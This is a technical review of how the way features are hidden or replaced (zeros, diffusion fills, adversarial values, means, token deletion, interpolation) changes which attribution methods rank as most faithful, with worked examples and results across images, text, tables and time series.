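Zhu, Jin and colleagues proposed a test called FUD in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (ICLR 2026). They object to setting pixels to zero because this makes them black, and blacking out part of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for "black cat". They also object to ordinary generative fills, which can introduce new evidence for the predicted class.

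FUD removes the least relevant pixels first and records the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. A higher score is better, because a good method keeps the pixels that matter until the end. Let $M$ be 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and let $\epsilon$ be random noise. The fill starts from

$$x^{T} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \epsilon$$

and then takes repeated steps

$$x^{t-1} = x^{t} + c\,\big[\nabla \log P(x^t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x^t)\big] + \sqrt{2c}\;\epsilon,$$

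restoring the visible pixels each time. The first gradient, called the score, points towards more probable images, and a diffusion model estimates it. The second points towards images that the classifier assigns more confidently to the predicted class $y$, so subtracting it steers the fill away from that class. Zhu and colleagues add the second term only once the image has become realistic enough for the classifier's gradient to be meaningful.

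Because of that term, FUD does not estimate the conditional average. The two gradients together describe a distribution in which each plausible fill has a weight proportional to $1/f$, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. If the procedure sampled exactly from this distribution, the average output would be

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f \cdot \tfrac{1}{f} \,\big|\, x_S\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{f} \,\big|\, x_S\big]} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{f} \,\big|\, x_S\big]},$$

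the harmonic mean of the outputs over plausible fills. Low values dominate a harmonic mean. For two equally plausible fills with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and hiding 10% to 90% of the pixels. The table gives the ranks of seven methods, calculated from the published scores. Infidelity is the average squared error from using the attribution scores to predict how perturbations change the output. Boundary-based and guided integrated gradients are variants of integrated gradients. The other three less familiar methods use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the classifier.

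| Method | FUD | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Saliency | 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Local attribution | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Iterative search attribution | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

FUD's ranking of all 11 methods has a correlation of −0.02 with the ranking from insertion, 0.23 with deletion and −0.15 with infidelity. The comparison with insertion is the most informative because FUD removes the least relevant pixels first, which is the insertion test run backwards. The order of removal therefore can't explain the disagreement, and the main remaining difference is the fill.

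### Is FUD more reliable?

The best evidence for FUD comes from an out-of-distribution detector used to distinguish altered images from untouched ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. On the ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 for images from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 for images from FUD. On the transformer, the scores were 0.88 and 0.65. FUD's images are much harder to recognize as altered than those from the insertion and deletion tests. ROAD's simple linear fill scored close to FUD on the ResNet-50, at 0.71, but was easier to detect on the transformer, at 0.76.

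Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images score best on most standard measures of image quality, which compare the altered image with the original. A generator that restored every hidden pixel perfectly would get a perfect score without removing any information, so good scores are weak evidence that FUD's fills suit a test that relies on hiding features.

The confidence curves were smoother too. For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, Kendall's $\tau$, which here measures how consistently the curve declines, rose from 0.22 to 0.69. A smooth curve is easier to interpret, but random removal can also produce one, so smoothness doesn't show that the ranking is right. The experiments include neither a random heatmap nor a case with a known correct ranking.

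FUD does not rank its inventors' own methods highly. Four of the 11 methods come from earlier papers led by Zhu, and none finished above sixth under FUD, although two of them took the top two places on both insertion and infidelity. FUD's removal order may instead favour methods that accumulate gradients along a path, which took its top four places. With Blücher and colleagues' diffusion fills, integrated gradients, one such method, ranked first when the least relevant patches were removed first, as in FUD, and last when the order was reversed. The comparison is loose because FUD steers its fill away from the predicted class, which makes the fill harsher.

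### Adversarial values in place of plausible ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, argue that both zeros and fills from neighbouring values are unreliable. Zeros create artefacts, while interpolation can leave predictive information behind. Their alternative, Adversarial Information Masking, doesn't need a generative model. It first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input in ten steps of the form

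$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^{t})\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the copy within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Hsieh and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ so that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance level. To hide a feature, the tester then takes its value from this copy:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}},$$

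where $M$ is now 1 for the *hidden* features.

They compared this replacement with zeros and with ROAD's fill, which they adapted to sound and EEG recordings. They used nine datasets, three each of images, sounds and EEG. They scored attribution methods mainly by the area between the accuracy curves for the two removal orders, relative to the drop in accuracy when everything is replaced. The table shows the method they name as most faithful under each replacement. "Signed" versions keep negative scores, and "absolute" versions drop the sign.

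| Input and features | Adversarial values | Neighbour fill | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, waveform | Saliency | Integrated gradients, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute |
| Sound, spectrogram | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient, signed | SmoothGrad, signed |
| EEG, channels | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated gradients, signed | Integrated gradients, signed |
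| EEG, time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient times input, absolute | Integrated gradients, signed |
| EEG, frequency | Gradient, signed | SmoothGrad, signed | SmoothGrad, signed |

The change in the top-ranked method on images means little, because with adversarial values SmoothGrad-CAM++ scored 0.538 and Grad-CAM 0.533, a gap far smaller than the variation across datasets and networks. The ranking does reverse on spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time. The signed gradient had the best score with the neighbour fill, 0.657, but scored only 0.003 with adversarial values, about the same as a random ordering.

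A linear classifier suggests why unsigned gradients do so well in the adversarial column. The attack moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ against its weight, so the replacement is $r_i = x_i - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$ and the drop is

$$\delta_i = w_i(x_i - r_i) = \varepsilon\,|w_i|.$$

Saliency therefore gives the best possible order for every input. Adversarial replacement measures how sensitive the model is to small, harmful changes in a feature. It does not remove the feature, which may still be plainly visible in the altered image.

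Hsieh and colleagues report two checks of reliability. The rankings from the two removal orders agreed best under adversarial values in 30 of 48 setups, under the neighbour fill in 10 and under zeros in 8. On ImageNet, however, they agreed best under the neighbour fill for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.49 to 0.61.

The other check uses random heatmaps, for which the two removal orders should produce the same curve. Adversarial values generally came closest. But the reverse of a random order is also random, so the expected difference is zero for any replacement that treats both orders alike. Replacing with zeros passed the check on images, with a difference of −0.001, even though the two rankings it produced disagreed badly.

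### Snow for snow

The main objection to generative fills is that they can put back the feature the test removed. *Back to the Baseline* shows how this affects the deletion test, using a well-known example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves relies on the snow instead. A correct heatmap for this classifier highlights the snow, so the tester hides the snow first. The generator fills the gap with more snow, because the dog and the rest of the winter scene are still visible. The classifier's output stays high, and the correct heatmap gets no credit. When the tester hides the dog, the generator may replace it with snow too, which adds to the evidence for the classifier's prediction.

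A generative fill can reverse a ranking if it restores the feature that was hidden. Suppose a classifier's output for "husky" is 0.7 if there is snow plus 0.3 if there is a dog. With a neutral replacement, hiding the snow first gives outputs of 1, 0.3 and 0, and hiding the dog first gives 1, 0.7 and 0. The method that ranks the snow first scores better, as it should, because the output drops faster. With a generator that restores the snow but replaces the dog with background, hiding the snow leaves the output at 1, while hiding the dog lowers it to 0.7. The method that ranks the dog first now scores better, because once both are hidden the fill is the same in either order.

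*Back to the Baseline* supports the objection with example photographs but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. The problem is likely to matter most for the faults that explanations should expose. If a classifier has learned that huskies come with snow, a generator trained on the same photographs has probably learned this too. FUD's generator and the classifiers it tested were all trained on ImageNet.

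### Do the replies work?

One response is to use a generator that isn't given the class. It can't be told to draw a husky, but the visible pixels can still reveal the class, so it can restore masked snow just as easily as a generator with labels. Agarwal and Nguyen's generator received no label, yet when they hid everything except the bird in a photograph, it filled the background with feathers and beaks.

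Averaging over many draws helps only if some of the fills lack snow. Suppose the original output is 0.95, and 90% of plausible fills contain snow and leave the output unchanged, while the other 10% show bare ground and lower it to 0.05. The average is 0.86, a drop of 0.09. More draws make this estimate more precise but don't make the drop larger. Under conditional resampling, 0.86 is the right answer because the visible pixels make snow likely, but it is misleading for a tester who wants to know whether this classifier uses the snow.

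FUD's extra term could make the dependence on snow much clearer. In the same example, the harmonic mean is $1/(0.9/0.95 + 0.1/0.05) = 0.34$, so the drop grows to 0.61. However, the same mechanism can exaggerate the importance of other regions, since a few unusual fills with low outputs are enough to lower the score.

Whether FUD works this way in practice depends on two details that the paper describes inconsistently. The first is the source of the gradient, which must be the classifier under test because another classifier may not rely on snow. The derivation uses the classifier under test, but the experimental setup lists a separate pretrained one. The second is when the term is added. In the main text, this happens after about 5% of the steps, before features of the class have formed. In an appendix, it happens only for the last 5%, when the snow may already be in place.

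Hiding larger regions is a more direct remedy. If all the snow is hidden, the generator has to fill the background using only the dog, and may draw a lawn or a sofa. But the feathers and beaks appeared when the whole background was hidden. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their fills can look unnatural when most of the image is missing. Large regions also make the test coarser, because two heatmaps that differ only in detail will hide much the same pixels.

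*Back to the Baseline* concludes that the replacement should not depend on the image, which rules out every conditional fill. Such a replacement avoids the husky problem but brings back visible seams where it meets the photograph. The paper leaves open the possibility that better conditional fills could become reliable.

### The generator's habits and its cost

The images a tester can use also depend on which classes the generator can draw and the classifier can recognize. Cohen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 20 images of each ImageNet class and kept a class only if the classifier recognized at least half of them. This left 661 of the 1,000 classes for the ResNet and VGG networks and 704 for the transformer.

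Repeating a test with a different generator is a simple way to check for such effects. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this in a study of how people and AI models describe scenes after an object has been erased. The paper warns that each generator has its own tendencies in filling gaps and may also change pixels outside them. Its main experiment used a diffusion model, and the difference it found between people and models remained in a repeat with 1,306 scenes from a different type of generator. Zhu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues each used a single generator, so it is unknown whether another would give the same rankings.

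Such repetitions are unattractive because they take so long. FUD takes about 4 seconds for one image and one attribution method with 100 denoising steps, and about 0.4 seconds with 10. At the slower setting, 1,000 images and 11 methods take about 12 hours per classifier, and averaging over ten draws would take about five days. Different attribution methods hide different pixels, so they can't share fills. Adversarial replacement needs much less computation because one adversarial copy of each input works for every method and every step.

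## Do rankings also change for text, tables and time series?

In text, tables and time series, the scores of attribution methods also depend on what replaces the removed features. The ranking of the methods changes in some experiments on each kind of data, most clearly for time series. Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, where a tester can look at a filled patch and see whether it seems natural. Words, table columns and readings over time need other replacements, which can fail in other ways.

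### Ways to hide a word

A tester can hide a word in at least five ways:

- *Delete it.* The text closes up around the gap, so the later words move forward. The sentence can also change its meaning, as when "The film is not good" becomes "The film is good".
- *Put a mask token in its place.* This is a special symbol for a missing word. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learned from texts with masked words, so the symbol is familiar to them. Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, did not learn this way.
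- *Put a padding token in its place.* Padding normally brings short texts up to a common length, and the software tells the model to ignore it. In the middle of a sentence, without that instruction, it is just a strange word.
- *Set its embedding to zero.* The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. No real word has an embedding of all zeros.
- *Substitute other words.* Words drawn from a language model fit the surrounding text, which approximates conditional resampling. Words taken from other texts in the dataset amount to marginal resampling.

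Substitute words from a language model look the most natural, but Hase and colleagues found that they can lower a classifier's accuracy more than an obvious gap does. The model will almost always fill the gap in "The acting was …" with a judgment, which can be the opposite of the reviewer's.

### Seven language models and two ways of hiding words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deletion with substitution on seven generative language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For substitution, they used spans of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the answer. They tested two attribution methods, attention weights and gradients.

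Their test keeps the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that a method rates highest and hides the rest. Four-fifths of the text is therefore either missing or foreign, which gives the hiding operation a lot of influence. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(r)$ the score when only the top tokens $r$ remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty input. The share of the prediction that survives is

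$$\frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}.$$

If the full text scores 0.78, the top tokens 0.72 and an empty input 0.50, the share is $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. The method's *win rate* is the percentage of random sets it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. Since the random sets go through the same operation, a general drop in the model's confidence on odd-looking text affects both sides of the comparison.

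The largest gap in win rate between deletion and substitution was 44 percentage points, for attention in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with substitution. This gap is an outlier, since the median gap for attention across the 21 combinations of a model and a short-text dataset was 1.7 points and the second-largest was 11. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 combinations.

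On long film reviews, substitution gave a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models, by more than 20 points for two of them. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review badly damages the text, while substitution preserves its length. They say deletion inflates scores on short texts. Because nobody knows which tokens these models relied on, the win rates show only that the two operations differ.

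Whether the *order* of the two methods changes depends on the model and the task:

| Model and task | Operation | Attention | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Deletion | **86.4%** | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Substitution | 42.6% | **83.4%** |
| Llama 3.1, sentence pairs | Deletion | 85.2% | **97.2%** |
| Llama 3.1, sentence pairs | Substitution | 74.0% | **90.1%** |
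| GPT-2, short reviews | Deletion | **59.8%** | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | Unknown-word token | 12.9% | **22.0%** |
| GPT-2, short reviews | Padding token | 13.4% | **21.6%** |

For Llama 3.2, attention's lead under deletion is within the margin of error, since the 95% interval around 86.4% runs from 82.1% to 90.7%. A tester who used only deletion would have called the methods equal, but gradients lead by 41 points under substitution. For Llama 3.1, both win rates fell, but gradients stayed ahead. Basu and Chakraborty report that attention beat gradients on short reviews under both deletion and substitution.

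The GPT-2 reversal is harder to interpret. Whichever token replaced the hidden words, both methods did far worse than random choices, so the test was probably not measuring anything useful. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking produces degenerate outputs in models of this type, and they leave masking out of their main experiments.

Other choices also reversed the order. GPT-2's win rates on short reviews were 72.7% for attention and 62.0% for gradients with a standard prompt, but 43.4% and 55.2% with a minimal prompt. On German reviews, gradients led when the test kept 10% of the tokens, and attention led when it kept 20%. Because the ranking of these two methods changes so easily, a reversal in a single setup is weak evidence about the operation in general. The paper's practical advice deserves similar caution, because it recommends gradients for sorting news by topic even though attention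 had the higher win rate for six of the seven models under deletion.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested six languages other than English, but for those languages they report substitution results only for attention. The scores changed, and in German, for example, the win rate of attention in the DeepSeek model fell from 43.2% to 12.0%. These results don't show whether the ranking of methods changed.

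This choice gets less attention in other recent work on generative models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open language model can help to explain a closed one, and removes sentences from a prompt to measure how much each matters. Its robustness checks vary, among other things, the statistic, how the model's answer is read off, the length of the removed segments and the selection of prompts, but they do not vary what replaces a removed sentence.

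### A shipment that goes 7% to Zambia

Tables often contain yes-or-no columns, where the mean is an impossible value. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, studied models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea. Of the 47 features, four are numbers, such as weight and price, and 43 are yes-or-no columns, one for each of 38 destination countries and five product groups.

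Of the 5,964 shipments, 435 went to Zambia, so the mean of the Zambia column is 0.07. A tester who replaces the column with its mean creates a shipment that goes 7% to Zambia. Given this value, a logistic regression moves 7% of the way from "no" to "yes". A decision tree usually splits such a column at one half, so it treats 0.07 the same as 0, or "no". Mean replacement then doesn't change the tree's prediction for shipments to other countries, because their value in the column was already 0.

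Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five features that SHAP or LIME rated highest and measured the average change in the predicted probability of air transport. They ran this test once with means as replacements and once with values drawn at random from each column. The second method keeps every yes-or-no feature at 0 or 1. The table shows the averages over six models.

| Features replaced | Column means | Random draws from the column |
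|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 19.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.9 points |

Using random draws instead of means raised all three scores here but did not change the ranking. The scores may have risen because a draw sometimes sets a column to "yes" when the mean leaves it at "no". SHAP's lead over LIME shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4. Comparing only two methods is a weak test of stability, because only one reversal is possible. The two methods' results for individual models also overlapped. With means, the change ranged from 14.0 to 24.4 points for SHAP and from 9.2 to 23.7 for LIME, so the order may differ from model to model. The advantage over random removal is much more certain. With random draws, SHAP beat every one of 20 random orders for all six models in all 20 repetitions.

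Random draws still produce impossible shipments. They can give a shipment a second destination, as Balfaqih and Arief point out, and they can leave it with none. Nigeria received about 13% of the shipments, so when a tester hides the Nigeria column of a shipment to Nigeria, the draw is "no" about 87% of the time, which leaves the shipment with no destination.

Balfaqih and Arief suggest that conditional replacement would close this gap, but they did not try it. It would create a new problem if the tester hid one column at a time. Every shipment has exactly one destination, so if the other 37 country columns are all "no", the hidden one must be "yes". A perfect conditional draw would restore Nigeria every time, and the most important feature in the prediction would appear to have no effect. To avoid this, the tester has to treat the 38 columns as one feature and hide them together.

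Categories can also be coded as numbers, which makes zero a poor replacement. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 each stand for a category. Setting this feature to zero assigns it to the first category instead of removing it. The mean has a similar weakness even for ordinary numbers. It lies in the middle of the data, but Sarpong and Commey note that it can still be highly atypical. If half of a firm's parcels weigh 1 kilogram and half weigh 99, no parcel weighs close to the mean of 50.

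Haug and colleagues studied how the replacement used *inside* an attribution method affects its results on tables. They gave integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces the difference from a reference input back through the network) and two versions of SHAP six references each, on five datasets. To compare the results, they hid the top features, always replacing them with random noise. References drawn uniformly from a feature's range, or taken from the most distant data point, often did no better than random scores. Zero, the data's average and a slightly noisy copy of the input did better, but no reference was best everywhere. Because they never varied the test's own replacement, their results can't show whether another one would have changed the order, though researchers sometimes cite the study as evidence that the replacement matters for tables.

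However, rankings for tables can change, as they did when Han and colleagues switched from zeros to added noise. The freight ranking may have held because a column's mean and draws from that column differ far less than zeros and added noise do.

### Spikes, plateaus and straight lines

In a time series, such as the sound of an engine or a patient's heart rate, each value is usually close to its neighbours. Suppose a sensor reads 2.0, 2.1, 2.0. Replacing the middle value with zero creates a sudden drop, which a fault-detection classifier may mistake for a fault. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019), which brought the hiding test to time series, warned that a zero can indicate an anomaly. Drawing a straight line between the neighbours gives 2.0, which avoids the drop but hides almost nothing.

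Replacing a stretch of the series removes more than replacing single points. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) added such intervals to the test because changing single points does not show whether a model has learned how values depend on one another over time. Filling a stretch with zeros creates a flat segment with a jump at each end, unless the signal crosses zero there. *CoLaX* (2026) avoids these jumps by filling stretches with linear interpolation, but it does this inside its attribution method and does not test the fill against others.

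A tester can also replace a segment with one from another series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes two established tests. One takes replacement values from a series of the opposite class, and the other draws them from a fixed distribution. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the replacement values, because the tests also treat negative attribution scores differently. One ranks features by absolute score, and the other ignores every feature whose score is not positive.

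### Sixteen replacements

Schlegel and Keim (2023) made the widest comparison, in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. They tested seven attribution methods with 16 ways of replacing values, on two datasets of engine recordings (FordA and FordB) and one of household electricity use. Nine of the replacements changed single points, and seven changed stretches of a tenth of the series. Schlegel and Keim did not test interpolation or swapping segments. For each method, they replaced more and more of the highest-rated points, up to three-quarters of the series, and counted how many series changed predicted class, with a higher count being better.

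The table shows the counts for five of the methods on FordA, which has 3,601 series in two classes.

| Replacement | Saliency | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single points | 1,744 | 1,746 | 1,743 | **2,029** | 1,743 |
| Zero, stretches | 1,743 | 1,789 | 1,756 | **1,807** | 1,743 |
| Values below the normal range, stretches | **2,088** | 1,768 | 1,804 | 1,639 | 2,049 |

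Occlusion ranks first when the replacement values are zeros and last when they are extremely low, in which case saliency ranks first. On the electricity data, DeepLIFT ranked first with seven of the replacements, saliency with four, integrated gradients with three and Kernel SHAP with two. Zero and the series' own mean gave identical counts because the data had been standardized. On FordB, however, Kernel SHAP ranked first with all seven kinds of replaced stretches, although its count ranged from 1,822 to 3,472 out of 3,636.

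Schlegel and Keim recommend testing with several replacements and combining the results. Their measure is rather coarse, however, because it counts a series as a success even if its predicted class changed only after most of the points had been replaced. When they replaced single points with zeros, six of the seven methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746 of the FordA predictions, just under half of the dataset. It is more likely that the zeros eventually pushed nearly every series into the same class than that six methods are equally good. Predictions would then change for the series first assigned to the other class, whatever the attribution method.

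### A replacement that works for only one class

Suppose a classifier reports an engine fault when it finds a burst of large values. If a tester replaces the burst with zeros, the classifier's output for "fault" drops. A normal recording has no burst, and adding zeros doesn't make it look less normal. Its output for "normal" stays high whichever points the tester hides, so all attribution methods tie. If the tester uses a large constant instead of zero, normal recordings begin to look faulty, but faulty ones still look faulty, so the methods tie on the faulty recordings instead.

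This can change which method ranks best. Suppose that if the test worked on both faulty and normal recordings, method A would score 0.6 on faulty ones and 0.2 on normal ones, and method B would score 0.4 and 0.5. Masking with zeros makes every normal recording score 0, so the averages over equal numbers of each are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. Masking with the large constant makes every faulty recording score 0 instead, so the averages are 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B, although the heatmaps haven't changed.

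In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this one-sidedness in many real tests. They compared five attribution methods on four datasets and two networks, using six main replacements and a range of constants from −2 to 2. Like the symmetric relevance gain, their score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, but it covers only the first half of the points. On FordB, predictions for one class hardly changed under any of the main replacements, while predictions for the other class did change.

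Occlusion ranked first in 37 of the 48 combinations of dataset, network and main replacement. The top place was therefore fairly stable overall, but not on Wafer, a collection of sensor readings from chip manufacturing. The table shows the scores for a ResNet. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over randomly chosen reference inputs.

| Replacement | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Gradient SHAP | Occlusion |
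|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the most recent points | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.172 | **0.329** |
| Zero | −0.019 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.050 | **0.138** |
| Random noise | −0.060 | −0.105 | 0.006 | **0.084** | −0.164 |

Replacing points with zero or with the local mean gives nearly the same ranking, but the local-mean and noise rankings have a correlation of −0.7. Occlusion falls from first place to last, and its score is negative, which means hiding the points it rated least important did more damage than hiding those it rated most important.

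To detect one-sided results, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes with average scores $a$ and $b$ and equally many series in each, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a, b),$$

so it is simply the score for the class on which the method does worse. Occlusion's 0.329 on Wafer shrinks to 0.038. It follows that the method scored about 0.62 on one class and 0.04 on the other, and that nearly all of its winning score came from half of the data. With noise, the two scores were about 0.04 and −0.37.

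A low score for one class could also be accurate, since a method may explain that class badly. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with artificial series that had a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, planted at a known place in random noise. The two classes differed only in how strong or how long the pattern was. In seven of eight datasets, the attribution methods located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. In six of the eight, however, the other class scored better on the hiding test. Differences between classes on the hiding test therefore do not reliably reflect how well a method finds the pattern.

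The experiment also compared replacing values with zeros and replacing them with noise that matched the background. With the classes weighted equally, the same method ranked first under both in at least 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and network, but the scores changed a lot. For example, when integrated gradients was used to explain the InceptionTime network on series with rising trends of different strengths, the scores for the two classes were 0.18 and 0.33 with noise, and −0.01 and 0.72 with zeros. The noise closely resembled the parts of these series that contain no pattern, so it was a more natural way to remove a pattern here than it would be in an engine recording or a heart trace.

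### Readings from intensive care

The most recent comparison uses hospital records, which contain readings taken by nurses and machines at irregular intervals. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attribution method called TI-SAE. It learns a set of recurring patterns from a model's internal activity and scores each reading by its contribution to the patterns that drive the prediction. The paper compares TI-SAE with other methods on five models that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict outcomes such as death in hospital.

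Yeo and colleagues hid the highest-rated 10% to 50% of the readings in three ways. They replaced a reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same kind (imputing), replaced it with the median for that kind of reading, or deleted it, which is possible because most of these models accept a list of any length. They call the second option "marginal", but this report counts a fixed median as a mask. The table shows the best-ranked method in each case, with the average change in the prediction.

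| Model | Nearest reading | Median | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on discrete values | TI-SAE, 0.086 | Integrated gradients, 0.100 | TI-SAE, 0.197 |
| The same, pretrained | TI-SAE, 0.076 | Integrated gradients, 0.086 | TI-SAE, 0.071 |
| HyMaTE | TI-SAE, 0.097 | TI-SAE, 0.099 | Attention, 0.143 |
| BAT | TI-SAE, 0.043 | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.071 | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.100 |
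| STraTS | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.071 | Integrated gradients, 0.106 | Dynamask, 0.252 |

Temporal saliency rescaling is a two-step gradient method for time series, and Dynamask learns which readings to hide. On every model, the method that scores highest depends on how the tester removes or replaces readings. Some of these changes in the winner are too small to matter. When medians replace readings on HyMaTE, TI-SAE leads two other methods by 0.001, while the standard deviations are about 0.004. Other changes are large, as on STraTS, where Dynamask scores more than twice as high as any other method when the tester deletes readings, but half as high as the winner when the tester replaces them with the nearest reading.

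Yeo and colleagues used the nearest reading as the replacement in their main results because they consider it the most realistic. With it, they report that TI-SAE is the most faithful method on four of the five models, compared with two under deletion and one under medians. As with photographs, a realistic replacement can put back what the tester meant to hide. If a patient's heart rate stays near 130 all night, the nearest reading is also about 130. Hiding readings at random changed the predictions by 0.002 to 0.007 with the nearest reading and by 0.014 to 0.025 with medians, so the nearest reading seems to remove less information.

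### Studies that tried one replacement

Several recent evaluations of time-series methods use only one way of replacing values. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, replaces the most important past values with the average of their channel. Its own method ranks first or ties for first on three of four datasets, but the comparison doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with a different replacement.

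*EXCODER* (2026) uses a different replacement for each type of model. It replaces a stretch with a fixed value such as zero for models that read the raw series, and with an "unknown" symbol for models that read the series as a string of discrete symbols. Each replacement makes sense for its type of model, but a difference between the two types may come from the replacements. *EXCODER* also replaces randomly chosen positions for both types, which shows how strongly each type reacts to its replacement when no explanation guides the choice of positions.

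## Can a method win because of the replacement the tester chose?

A replacement can favour an attribution method in two ways. The method may use the same replacement to compute its scores, so that the test repeats part of the method's own calculation. Or the tester may try several replacements and report only the one that gives a preferred method its best result. A reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether either has happened.

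### When the test repeats the method's calculation

In symbols, the occlusion score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f(x) - f\big(\tilde{x}(N \setminus \{i\})\big).$$

When a deletion test uses the same replacement and patches as occlusion, it first hides the patch that occlusion ranks highest. The output is then $f(x) - \max_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the drop in output when only patch $i$ is replaced. No other method can get a lower output at this step. Saliency doesn't guarantee the lowest output because it never replaces anything. RISE and Shapley values also use inputs with many features replaced, like those in the later steps of the test.

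This advantage can be fair, because a tester who wants to know what happens when pixels turn black should prefer a method that measures that. However, the result is misleading if the tester concludes that the method is more faithful in general. In the earlier linear example, occlusion with the mean ranked first when the test also used the mean, but second when the test used zero.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing features, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track the change in probability. The paper instead tracks how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken the bound.

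For methods that replace one feature at a time, the bound can fail after the first step if features interact. Take $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with zero as the replacement in both the method and the test. Replacing $x_1$ alone changes nothing because $x_2$ keeps the maximum at 1, and the same holds for replacing $x_2$ alone. Occlusion therefore ranks $x_3$ first, which gives outputs of 1.3, 1, 1 and 0 and a deletion score of 0.825. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which rank $x_3$ last and give outputs of 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0, for a better score of 0.725. Both methods use the same replacement as the test, but only the Shapley values give the best order.

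### Shapley values with four replacements

Blücher and colleagues measured how much a method gains from using the same replacement as the test. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches per image on the standard ResNet50, using each of four replacements, and tested each version with all four. They left out their fifth replacement, the diffusion model, because it would have taken too much computation. The table shows how far each version's symmetric relevance gain fell below that of the version that used the same replacement as the test.

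| Replacement in the Shapley values | Test: mean | Test: training patches | Test: single colour | Test: fill from surrounding pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **0** | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training patches | 0.001 | **0** | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Single colour | 0.011 | 0.061 | **0** | 0.062 |
| Fill from surrounding pixels | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | **0** |

The matched version had the highest gain in three of the four tests. In the test with a single colour, Shapley values based on training patches beat it by 0.0015. Results were similar for deletion alone, where the matched version came first in three tests and was 0.0007 behind in the fourth.

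A mismatch between the method's replacement and the test's can lower the method's score by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.072, depending on the pair. The loss also depends on the direction of the mismatch. Shapley values based on training patches do almost perfectly in a test that uses the mean, but those based on the mean lose 0.065 in a test that uses training patches.

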